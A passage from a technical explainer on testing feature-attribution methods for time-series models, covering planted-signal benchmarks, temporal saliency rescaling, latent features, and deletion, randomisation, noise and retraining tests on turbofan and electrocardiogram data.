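Suppose a series has ten hourly readings, with a signal planted in hours 4 to 7, and a method returns these attributions:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Attribution | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

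Suppose the analyst selects the five hours with the largest attributions, which are hours 4, 5, 8, 3 and 7. Precision is the share of selected hours that are planted, which is 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of planted hours that are selected, which is 3/4 or 0.75.

Five is an arbitrary number, so the analyst goes down the whole ranking instead, adding one hour at a time. Recall rises by a quarter whenever a planted hour joins, which happens at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 8. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/8. The area under the precision-recall curve is therefore

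0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.775

A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking of a long series scores close to the fraction of hours that were planted. With only ten hours, four of them planted, a random ranking averages 0.53 rather than 0.4, so 0.775 is a smaller improvement over chance than it seems.

Baer's package includes other scores, which give different results for this attribution. Relevance mass accuracy is 62%, the share of total credit that falls on the planted hours. Relevance rank accuracy is 50%, because two of the four hours with the most credit are planted. The attribution passes the "pointing game" because the hour with the most credit is planted.

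### The benchmark of 2020

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran the first systematic test of this kind on series with many signals, using several model architectures. They built 70 datasets by combining ten layouts of planted readings with seven kinds of background. Each series had 50 signals and 50 time steps, or 2,500 readings. The planted readings could form a block in the middle, form a block that moved from series to series, cover a few time steps across most signals, or cover a few signals across most time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to the planted readings in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. They also used images of handwritten digits, treating one side of each image as time.

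They trained four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the series. They ran ten attribution methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, on models with accuracy above 95%, and used a random ranking as a control.

Their precision and recall count credit instead of readings:

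precision = credit on selected planted readings / credit on all selected readings

recall = credit on selected planted readings / credit on all planted readings

For the five hours selected above, precision becomes 0.58/0.83 = 0.70 and recall becomes 0.58/0.62 = 0.94. Recall calculated this way can be high even when the method misses planted readings, because a planted reading with no credit adds nothing to the denominator. A method that gave all its credit to hour 4 would have a recall of 1, despite missing the other three hours.

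Even so, most combinations of architecture and method failed. The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every signal at those steps, whether or not it carried information. For the pump, such a method would correctly pick out hour 12 but mark temperature, flow, pressure, vibration and current alike. The scores depended more on the architecture than on the method. For the LSTM, masking a method's highest-ranked readings lowered accuracy about as fast as masking readings in random order.

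Ismail and colleagues traced the problem to the mixing of time and signal. When they treated the whole series as an image and trained an ordinary image network on it, the attributions picked out the planted readings well. They also rearranged each digit into a single signal with 784 time steps, and the TCN's attributions were again easy to read. With two signals of 392 steps, or 28 signals of 28 steps, the attributions were harder to read. These comparisons show when the failure occurs but not why, and Ismail and colleagues call the exact mechanism an open question. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), reviewers criticised the lack of theory, and one objected that most of the submitted datasets were really images with one axis renamed. The published version uses backgrounds from time-series processes,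 but it generates the 50 signals independently, whereas a pump's temperature and motor current usually move together.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods were better at finding times than signals, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the two separately. Temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attributions for the original series.
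2. Set all signals at one time step to zero, compute the attributions again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. The total is that step's time score. Repeat for every step.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one signal at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives each signal a feature score.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

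Suppose a method gives the pump's temperature and flow at hour 12 the same attribution. Setting everything at hour 12 to zero changes the attributions by a total of 0.80. Setting only the temperature to zero changes them by 0.70, and setting only the flow to zero changes them by 0.10. Each input's score is the change for the whole hour multiplied by the change for that input, so the temperature scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, the flow scores 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the two inputs are no longer tied.

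The table gives results for the TCN on two layouts. The area under the precision-recall curve uses the credit-weighted definitions, so it is not comparable with the 0.775 above. The accuracy figure is the area under a curve that shows how accuracy changes as more of the top-ranked readings are masked. A lower value means accuracy falls faster.

| Method | Middle block, precision-recall | Middle block, accuracy | Moving block, precision-recall | Moving block, accuracy |
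|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

TSR improved the gradient on every measure, by almost half for the moving block. But the rescaled gradient's area under the precision curve was only 0.381 for the middle block, which suggests that most of the credit still went to readings without a signal. TSR did not help SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, probably because the noise also changes the attributions that TSR compares.

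TSR requires a lot of computation because every masked step or signal needs a new set of attributions. For the pump's 30 hours and five signals, with three hours above the threshold, it needs 30 + 3 × 5 = 45 extra sets. A faster version masks each hour once and each signal once, which takes 35 extra sets, and multiplies the hour scores by the signal scores. This can mark inputs the model doesn't use. If a model uses the temperature at hour 12 and the vibration at hour 28, both hours and both signals score highly, so the products also mark the temperature at hour 28 and the vibration at hour 12. The full version avoids this, but it needs a threshold, and one NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper gives little guidance on choosing it.

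### Newer methods and the same problem

Later papers report much better scores, usually for a method the paper itself introduces. *TimeX++* (2024) compares methods on FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset in which short rises and falls determine the class. In its examples, Integrated Gradients marks large areas and Dynamask often finds only one or two of the planted segments, while the new method focuses on the right peaks.

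In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) assign importance to whole segments of a series. Their method learns a few typical short patterns, called shapelets, and finds the stretches that resemble them. It then computes a Shapley value for each stretch, replacing a removed stretch with a straight line between its ends. They report that this outperforms existing methods on synthetic and real data. A method that looks for short patterns has an advantage when researchers have planted short patterns in the data, so the synthetic results are weaker evidence about failures that develop in other ways.

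*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions using learned "concepts" instead of time steps. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, learns to reconstruct the series. Training also penalises differences between the explained model's outputs for the original and reconstructed series. Switching off a concept and rebuilding the series gives the model a new input that is meant to resemble real data. Oublal and colleagues report better scores than earlier methods, including Integrated Gradients, Dynamask and WinIT, on the synthetic datasets FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV.

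For FreqShapes, the paper reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.741 and a faithfulness score of 2.12. The faithfulness score measures how much the output changes when the relevant concepts are switched off. The paper reports the same two scores for an energy-demand dataset. Two such different datasets are unlikely to match on both, so one pair may be a copying error, and the FreqShapes result needs checking.

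These results do not show that anyone has fixed the failure that Ismail and colleagues reported in 2020, when methods found the right time step but confused the signals within it. The same methods did well when there was only one signal. FreqShapes and SeqComb-UV each have a single signal, and Huang and colleagues also describe their method for a single signal. High scores on such data show that a method can find the right time step, which is easier than also identifying the right signal.

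Baer's package can generate series with many signals and place the planted pattern in chosen ones, so it could support a common test. So far researchers have mostly written their own generators, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare, and the package's paper does not compare any attribution methods. *Don't get me wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on six real datasets with five measures of quality, and no method was consistently best. Those datasets had no planted answer, but the study did not identify a method that users could adopt without testing it first.

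### When the signal has no location

The sign of a coming failure may be a property of the whole series, such as the frequency of a failing bearing's vibration or the downward trend in pressure from a slow leak. Using a mask assumes instead that the signal is at particular points in the series.

Suppose a model outputs the slope of the bearing temperature from five hourly readings of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 °C. The slope is 1 °C per hour, and its formula multiplies the readings by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and adds the results. With 60 °C as the reference value for every hour, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. These are correct for the model and add up to its output of 1. But a display of them would highlight the first and last hours and leave the middle blank, and an engineer could easily conclude that two separate events had occurred.

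When a model relies on a frequency, the explanation spreads credit across many peaks and troughs, so no single one stands out. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, add that it is unclear what the data would look like without such a feature. In a table, zero or the average can stand in for a missing number, but replacing one reading of a wave leaves most of the wave in place.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested this directly in *What about the Latent Space?*. They generated series as sums of sine waves and ran ten experiments. In four, the label depended on a short pattern at a fixed or random position. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of the main wave. These are latent features, which generate the series but do not appear in it as separate readings. They trained six classifiers to predict the labels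 and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP. The table shows the accuracy of four of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Short pattern | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85% | 97% | 52% | 99.8% |
| Convolutional network | 62% | 96% | 96% | 99.8% |
| TCN | 74% | 96% | 98% | 99.8% |
| LSTM with input attention | 93% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

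When the label depended on a latent feature, the attribution methods did not produce interpretable results, whether judged by eye or by quantitative scores. Poor models cannot be the general explanation, because these classifiers learned the latent features well, except for the LSTM on phase, which was close to guessing. The convolutional network was far more accurate on frequency than on the short patterns that a heat map can show well.

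Schröder and colleagues also ran the experiments on real bearing data from Case Western Reserve University, in which the relevant latent patterns are known. Three classifiers reached accuracies between 98% and 99.9%, and they present the results as evidence that the problem is serious for predictive maintenance. An accurate bearing monitor may therefore come with a heat map that gives the engineer almost no information. In an earlier workshop paper, *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), Schröder reported knowing of no post-hoc method that could highlight latent information.

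*What about the Latent Space?* recommends two ways around the problem. The first is to show the user a similar series from the other class. In the amplitude and phase experiments, plotting the two series together made the difference in their peaks visible. The second is to compute the suspected features beforehand and give them to the model as inputs, so that "frequency" can receive its own attribution. If the model already exists, an analyst can instead write the series as a sum of waves and attribute the output to the strength of each wave. These frequency-based approaches need a good guess about the kind of feature involved. For example, a brief temperature rise at hour 12 would be one spot on an hourly display but would spread over many frequencies.

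### What the model could use and what it did use

The mask shows where information was available. Baer describes the usual assumption that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if nothing else separates the classes. Even if this assumption holds, the model may use only part of the feature.

The 2020 benchmark shows how large this gap can be. With its simplest background, each planted reading averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts the class from the sign of the sum of k planted readings is right with probability Φ(√k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One reading gives 84% accuracy, and three give 96%. In the larger blocks, more than 875 of the 2,500 readings are planted, so a model could pass the 95% threshold using only three of them.

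A correct attribution can then score badly. In the ten-hour series with a plant in hours 4 to 7, a model might use only hours 4 and 5, equally. The first row of this table is the correct attribution for that model. Its eight zeros are tied, so those hours enter the selection at the same time, at a precision of 4/10.

| Attribution | Area under the precision-recall curve | Credit on hours the model uses |
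|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each on hours 4 and 5 | 0.70 | 100% |
| The attribution scored earlier | 0.775 | 50% |
| 0.25 each on hours 4 to 7 | 1.00 | 50% |

The correct attribution comes last. Relevance mass accuracy would give it a better score, 1.00, but would give the third row the same score.

A method can score well without explaining the model, by finding unusual patterns in the data. Oublal and colleagues trained one version of their autoencoder only to reconstruct the series with few active concepts, leaving out every training term that involves the model being explained. This version still scored 0.521 on FreqShapes.

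This weakness affects some of Ismail and colleagues' findings more than others. Low recall may mean only that the models used few of the planted readings. The credit given to signals without information is harder to explain this way, because a model gains nothing from using them. But an LSTM or a TCN applies the same weights at every time step, so if a signal carries information at some steps and only noise at others, the network may respond to the noise as well. An attribution that marks the noise would then be faithful.

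Because a model might not need every planted reading, Ismail and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked readings with values drawn from the original distribution and measured how much accuracy fell. The two tests often conflicted. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked readings lowered accuracy fastest when replaced had the lowest precision and recall for the planted readings.

Researchers can instead check which hours the model relies on before they score any attribution. Since x = n + f, they can remove the pattern f from hours 6 and 7, keep the noise n the same and run the model again. If the output stays the same, but falls when they remove the pattern from hours 4 and 5, they can narrow the mask to hours 4 and 5. They also need to test each half of the pattern alone, in case either is enough. Half a pattern may be off-distribution unless the training data included partial patterns.

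Removing the whole pattern tests for shortcuts, which Baer warns can arise when the generator leaves other differences between the classes. Suppose a researcher plants a wave only in the failing pumps' series, which doubles their variance, and then rescales every series to the same variance. The noise outside the window in the failing series shrinks to 71% of its former amplitude, so a model could predict failure from that quieter noise without using the wave. If the model still predicts failure after the researcher removes the wave from the rescaled series, the mask is wrong for that model.

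A better-designed planted signal can force a model to use more of it. If a pump fails only when two planted spikes point in the same direction, and all four combinations of directions are equally common, neither spike alone helps predict the outcome. An accurate model must use both spikes, although it may still use only one hour of each.

When we write the model by hand, we know which inputs it uses. If the formula is the average of hours 4 and 5, any credit a method gives to hour 8 needs a justification. The correct credit for each hour still depends on how removing an input is defined, as we saw with the hand-built models that differ only on inputs outside the data. Short formulas also lack the layers of states mixing information from different inputs that make trained networks hard to explain, so a method can work on a formula and fail on a network.

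## Testing the explanation of a model in use

A model in use has no planted signal to check an explanation against. An analyst can only delete the top-ranked readings, scramble the model's weights, add noise, retrain the model or run a second attribution method, and see what changes. Each of these tests can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one. They also measure different things. Löffler and colleagues scored nine methods with six tests and found the six scores independent of one another.

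### Jet engines that run to failure

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up*, ran several of these tests on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated data on turbofan jet engines run until they fail. They trained small networks to predict remaining useful life from the last 30 cycles of sensor readings and capped predictions at 125 cycles. On the simplest of the four datasets, the typical error was 15.5 cycles for an LSTM and 16.1 for a transformer.

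The team rescaled each sensor's readings so that their average in the training data is zero. For 40 test engines, they applied Integrated Gradients and occlusion to the LSTM and took attention weights from the last layer of the transformer. In the table, distances are in cycles, and agreement is Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Network | Change after deleting the top 20% | Distance left after inserting only the top 20% | Agreement after adding noise | Agreement between two seeds |
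|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | not measured |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or occlusion for reports that maintenance engineers will read, and would use attention weights only to show which times the network weighted.

### Deletion and insertion

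A deletion test checks whether the prediction depends on the top-ranked cells, where a cell is one sensor's reading at one cycle. It sets those cells to zero and measures how far the prediction moves. An insertion test checks whether the same cells are enough to produce the prediction. It starts from a window of zeros, puts the cells back and measures how close the prediction comes to the original.

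A change of 36 cycles is more than twice the LSTM's typical error, but deleting a fifth of the readings at random would also move the prediction. Suppose a simple model adds up the effects of ten readings, and we delete a reading by setting it to zero. Deleting the first five would raise the predicted life by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 cycles respectively, and deleting any of the other five would not change it. Deleting the two most important readings therefore moves the prediction by 18 cycles, and deleting two at random moves it by 6 on average. If a method ranks the third and fourth readings highest, deleting those two moves the prediction by 10 cycles. To see that this is a poor result, we have to compare it with both the 6 cycles from random deletion and the 18 from a perfect ranking.

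Nguyen and colleagues do not report results for a random ranking, so readers cannot tell how much of the 36 cycles, or of the 13 for attention, is due to chance.

The comparison with attention has two further problems. The attention weights come from a different network, whose predictions may change less when readings are missing, regardless of which readings are removed. Each attention weight also applies to a whole cycle, so the top 20% consists of all the sensors in six cycles, while the other methods can pick the most important individual readings anywhere in the window. A fair comparison would run Integrated Gradients on the same transformer and add up its attributions within each cycle. The result supports the warning against using attention to identify a sensor, which these weights cannot do anyway, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they pick the right times.

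The deletion test also suits occlusion particularly well. Occlusion scores a cell by setting a short stretch of readings to zero, and the test also sets cells to zero. Integrated Gradients uses zeros as its reference input too. Löffler and colleagues warn that tests of this kind favour methods whose calculation resembles the test. Repeating the deletion with another replacement value would show how much the test results depend on the methods and the test both using zero.

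Even a correct ranking can score badly. Nguyen and colleagues rank cells by the absolute size of their attributions, so their test deletes cells that lengthen the predicted life together with cells that shorten it. If one cell adds 20 cycles and another subtracts 20, deleting both leaves the prediction unchanged.

The team also tested 20 engines from each of two harder datasets with six operating conditions. Deleting the inputs identified by occlusion moved the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. They write that the ranking does not reverse, but Integrated Gradients was half a cycle ahead on the first dataset. A lead that small over 40 engines means little, so the first dataset is better treated as a tie.

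### What a random ranking reveals

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) included a random ranking when they tested explanations of a forecasting model. The model reads 512 past values and forecasts the next 72. For each of the 72 forecasts, they replaced the top-ranked past values with averages. A forecast passed if this changed it by more than a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked values did. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that passed.

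| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial monitoring | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention did worse than chance on two datasets but beat Integrated Gradients on the weather data. TimeSHAP did better than Integrated Gradients on two datasets and worse on the other two. A recommendation based on one dataset, such as the turbofan data, may therefore not hold for another.

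Comparing an explanation's ranking with a random one is not always a sufficient test. Li and colleagues also measured the average change in the forecast as they removed increasing numbers of values. On the weather data, removing attention's top-ranked values changed the forecast by 0.092, compared with 0.026 for random values, but removing its bottom-ranked values changed it by 0.097. One possible reason is that both ends of the attention ranking consist of neighbouring values, and blanking out a continuous stretch changes the forecast more than blanking out scattered points. If so, a better control would delete a region of the same shape at a random place.

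Li and colleagues' own method, which has the best or joint-best pass rate on three of the four datasets, suggests another control. It measures how far the model's internal representation moves at each time step, and scores a past value by adding up these movements:

S(j) = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mⱼwⱼ

Here j is the position of the past value, m₁ is the most recent movement, and the weights w shrink with age. No term is negative, so the score can only grow with j. If the code follows the published formula, the method ranks past values only by age, in the same order for every forecast. The formula as written puts the oldest value first, but the published map has the most recent values on top, so the code may count j in the opposite direction.

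In that case, anyone could reproduce the ranking without looking at the model, by listing the newest values first. Recent values may well matter most, but such a list cannot show what distinguished one forecast from others. A newest-first ranking is therefore a useful control alongside the random ranking, especially for engines that wear out steadily. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary.

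Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, also included a random ranking. They tested six methods on three kinds of network and three datasets: synthetic series, the standard benchmark FordA, and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The score summarizes how fast the model's confidence falls as the analyst corrupts the top-ranked readings, and a higher score means a faster fall. Each cell of the table gives the scores for the three datasets in the order listed above.

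| Ranking | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.302, 0.181, 0.088 | 0.312, 0.214, 0.047 | 0.407, 0.248, 0.156 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291, 0.207, 0.099 | 0.335, 0.247, 0.025 | 0.362, 0.272, 0.150 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480, 0.364, 0.326 | 0.659, 0.485, 0.313 | 0.929, 0.438, 0.581 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554, 0.380, 0.348 | 0.757, 0.499, 0.341 | 0.943, 0.650, 0.619 |

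Turbé and colleagues write that corrupting the top-ranked readings systematically lowers the model's confidence more than corrupting random ones. This isn't true of KernelSHAP in their own table, where it scores below chance in four of the nine cases. Its score of 0.362 on the transformer would look like a modest success if the table had no random row for comparison.

Turbé and colleagues also compared the size of the attributions with the effect of corrupting the readings. If a group of readings receives 30% of the positive attribution, corrupting it should remove about 30% of the model's confidence. None of the methods followed this pattern. They conclude that attributions work better as a ranking of the readings than as shares of the prediction.

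### Inputs that no engine produces

Deleting values can also change a prediction just because the altered input is unlike the training data. As a simulated engine wears out, its sensor readings drift away from their averages. Setting scattered cells to zero makes a sensor's reading jump back to its average and away again several times within 30 cycles, a pattern that no engine in the training data shows.

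The problem is probably worse in the turbofan data with six operating conditions. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled each sensor over all the training engines, so zero may fall between a sensor's levels in two conditions and match neither. The larger changes on those datasets, up to 61 cycles, may be partly due to this rather than to better explanations.

One response is to retrain the model. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the analyst deletes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on data with deletions, so the deletions in the test data no longer make it unlike the training data.

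Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained model may use different inputs from the model under test. Suppose a pump's temperature and vibration carry the same information, and the original model uses only the temperature. A faithful explanation names the temperature. After the analyst deletes the temperature readings and retrains, the new model learns to use the vibration and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears worthless. The retraining test does measure well whether the deleted readings held information found nowhere else in the data, which a company may want to know when deciding which sensors to keep.

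Turbé and colleagues instead prepare the model for the test during its initial training. In each round of training, they replace up to 80% of the series with random numbers, in blocks of one to seven time steps. To test an explanation, they corrupt the readings it ranks highest in the same way. They test the same model they explain, and that model was trained on data with this kind of corruption.

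Training with gaps helps only if the developer plans for it, because a pump model already in service would have to be trained again. It may also change what a model relies on, because it rewards using several readings that can substitute for each other. Turbé and colleagues go too far when they say the loss of confidence cannot come from a shift in distribution. Their training gaps fall at random, but the test gaps fall wherever the explanation marks readings as important, such as over every peak at once.

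A simpler remedy is to choose less abrupt replacements. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) did this for electrocardiograms in *Signal or noise*. They trained 90 convolutional networks, ten from different random starting points for each of nine diagnoses, and applied 12 explanation methods to them. The data came from 873,710 recordings, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. In the deletion test, they replaced the top-ranked points with a straight line between their neighbours plus some noise, 1% at a time up to 30%.

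Before deletion, the networks scored a recording with the diagnosis higher than one without it more than 95% of the time. After deletion, this fell to about 50% (chance) for SmoothGrad, about 65% for the plain gradient and two other methods, and about 75% for most of the rest. It was still 92% for GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network to mark broad regions. By contrast, Löffler and colleagues found that GradCAM was among the best methods on their datasets when they deleted single points, though it did comparatively poorly when they deleted whole stretches.

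Arends and colleagues chose their replacement partly because it reveals less about the diagnosis. The position of a deleted region can reveal the diagnosis even when the original values are gone, for example if a method marks the end of the heartbeat for one diagnosis and the start for another. Retraining makes this worse, because a new model can learn to predict the diagnosis from the positions of the gaps.

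### Averages over classes and cases

The effect of a deletion also depends on what the model predicted. In the three-reading pump model from the earlier hand calculation, a deleted reading is replaced with zero, which means normal. For readings of 8, 2 and 1, the predicted risk is 0.95, and deleting the oldest reading lowers it to 0.27. For readings of 1, 1 and 1, the risk is 0.18, so the model gives an 82% probability that the pump is healthy. Deleting the newest reading, which matters most here, raises that probability to 97%. Both explanations are correct, but the first scores 0.68 and the second scores −0.15, because inserting a normal reading lowers support for a prediction of failure and raises it for a prediction of health.

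*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports experiments with four datasets, five attribution methods and several replacement strategies, in which the effect of deletion varied substantially between classes. The strategies with the best average scores often had the largest differences. An analyst who picks the replacement with the highest average score may therefore get one that works for failures but hardly tests the healthy cases. The paper recommends trying several replacements on each case, aimed at different predicted classes. Reporting the scores separately for each class would also show the problem.

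A difference between classes could also be real, since a method may explain failures better than healthy runs. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions* (Baer, 2025) describes a way to tell a real difference from one caused by the evaluation, by planting signals at known positions and comparing deletion scores with those positions for each class.

The same thing can happen when a model predicts remaining useful life, even though there are no classes. If an engine's readings are all close to average, replacing some of them with the exact average will barely change the prediction. The 36 cycles for Integrated Gradients is a mean over 40 engines in different conditions, so it does not show how many of the predictions changed at all.

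Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, show that results for individual series can differ widely from the average. They explained a network's predictions with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, and corrupted the 15% of points in each series that it ranked highest. The score fell by 0.66 on average. In two of their example series it fell sharply, and the highest-ranked points were on the short burst that defined the class. In two others it barely changed, and the highest-ranked points were scattered over the whole series.

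An engineer reads one explanation at a time, so the distribution matters more to her than the mean. She could run the deletion test on today's alert and compare the result with a few random deletions. Wei and colleagues caution that the score may not change, either because the explanation is wrong or because the case is so clear that the model would have kept its prediction after losing almost any 15% of the input.

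### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a model should depend on the model's trained weights. To check this, the analyst replaces the weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time from the output backwards, and computes the attributions again. The network's predictions become useless, so the explanation should change completely. If it stays the same, it reflects the input rather than what the network learned.

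Löffler and colleagues found that the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP consistently passed. They often got similar explanations for the trained and the randomised network from layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (a gradient that discards negative signals) and Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. In the electrocardiogram study by Arends and colleagues, most methods' explanations soon lost all resemblance to the originals, but those of guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient kept some. The two studies' results are therefore consistent for guided backpropagation but conflict for the plain gradient. The studies used different networks and different measures of similarity, and Arends and colleagues ran this test on only one of their 90 networks, which detects atrial fibrillation.

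An explanation can stay similar after the model's weights are randomized even if the method uses those weights. Suppose the readings, from oldest to newest, are 8, 2 and 1, and a linear model gives them weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each reading by its weight gives 2, 1 and 1. Random weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 give 4.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The oldest reading ranks highest both times because it is so large, and both explanations are correct for their model. Löffler and colleagues also cite later work showing that the outcome of this test depends on the data, and they advise against relying on it alone.

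Passing the test also proves little. A method that ranked a network's inputs in exactly the wrong order would pass, because its ranking would change completely when the weights changed. The test works best as an easy first filter, because it requires no retraining or choice of replacement value, though it does require access to the weights.

### Adding a little noise

Sensor readings are never exact, and an engineer would distrust an explanation that changed with every small fluctuation. Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the rescaled readings, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (a twentieth of each sensor's normal spread), and recomputed the attributions. The rankings before and after agreed at 0.98 for all three methods.

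Attention scored as well as Integrated Gradients for stability, although deleting its top cells moved the prediction only about a third as far as deleting those chosen by Integrated Gradients. Nguyen and colleagues rightly conclude that a heat map can be stable but unfaithful. A list that always put the newest cycle first would score a perfect 1 for stability. Löffler and colleagues found the same problem with layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided GradCAM. Both methods were relatively stable under noise, but their explanations often stayed the same when the network's weights were randomized.

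An unstable explanation may still be correct. If a little noise moves the predicted life from 80 cycles to 40, the model is unstable, and a faithful explanation should change with the prediction. The analyst therefore needs to record how far both the prediction and the explanation moved. The amount of noise should also match the noise in the real sensors. Nguyen and colleagues describe their noise level of 0.05 as a convention, not a figure from a sensor's datasheet.

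Another small change occurs every hour in a monitoring system, when the window moves forward and a temperature rise that was 18 hours old becomes 19 hours old. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) tested the effect of position by placing the same short series at the start, middle or end of a longer window filled with random noise. They trained the networks on all three positions and compared how each method ranked the readings in the series across positions. The table shows the agreement for Integrated Gradients on three datasets, measured by Kendall's τ.

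| Dataset | LSTM | Temporal convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Demand | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Wine | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Italy Power Demand | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For two of the three architectures, the ranking of the same readings depended almost entirely on their position in the window. Some of this dependence may be faithful to the model, because a network can learn to treat an early reading differently from a late one. But an engineer who watched the display for an afternoon would see the main reason given for the alert change from hour to hour, while the pump's history stayed the same. A test that adds noise to the readings would not have warned her that this could happen.

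### Training again from another starting point

Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights (set by a seed) usually reach similar accuracy, and an analyst can compare their explanations for the same input. In the turbofan study, the rankings from two LSTMs had an agreement of 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion, which Nguyen and colleagues call "usable, not interchangeable". This comparison used only one pair of networks and 40 engines, so a third network could have given noticeably different figures.

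It is also hard to tell from a correlation over all cells how much an engineer's display has changed. If ten readings are ranked from 1 to 10 and the first and third swap places, Spearman's ρ is still 0.95, but the display shows a different main reason. If the top three stay the same and the other seven reverse their order, ρ falls to 0.32, but an engineer who sees only the top three sees no change. She would learn more from a count of how often two networks share the same top few cells.

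The electrocardiogram study has much better data on this question, with ten networks for each of nine diagnoses. Arends and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Their averages for the separate diagnoses lie between 0.54 and 0.62, which does not quite fit that overall figure. Agreement ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. They measured agreement as the ordinary correlation between smoothed attributions, so these figures are not directly comparable with the turbofan figures.

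SmoothGrad ranked first in both the seed test and the deletion test, but its explanations still somewhat resembled the originals after the network's weights were randomized. Part of its high agreement between seeds may come from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same for every network.

Two equally accurate networks may compute different functions. If temperature and vibration both change before a failure, one network may learn to use temperature and the other vibration, and a faithful method must then explain them differently. Arends and colleagues treat low agreement as a lack of consistency, on the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. That principle does not cover networks that compute different functions, and Arends and colleagues themselves suggest that training can reach different but equally valid internal representations.

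Low seed agreement can therefore mean either that the networks differ or that the method is erratic. To help tell which, the analyst can delete the first network's top-ranked cells from the input of both networks, then do the same with the second network's list. If each list changes its own network's predictions much more than the other's, the networks rely on different readings. If both lists change both networks' predictions about equally, the difference between the lists is little evidence that the networks differ. Neither study reports such a test.

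A developer who is debugging one particular network can use an explanation even if retraining would change it. An engineer who takes the list as information about the engine has more reason to worry, because if the company retrains its model every few months, the sensors listed on her display may change even though the engine has not.

### Comparing several methods

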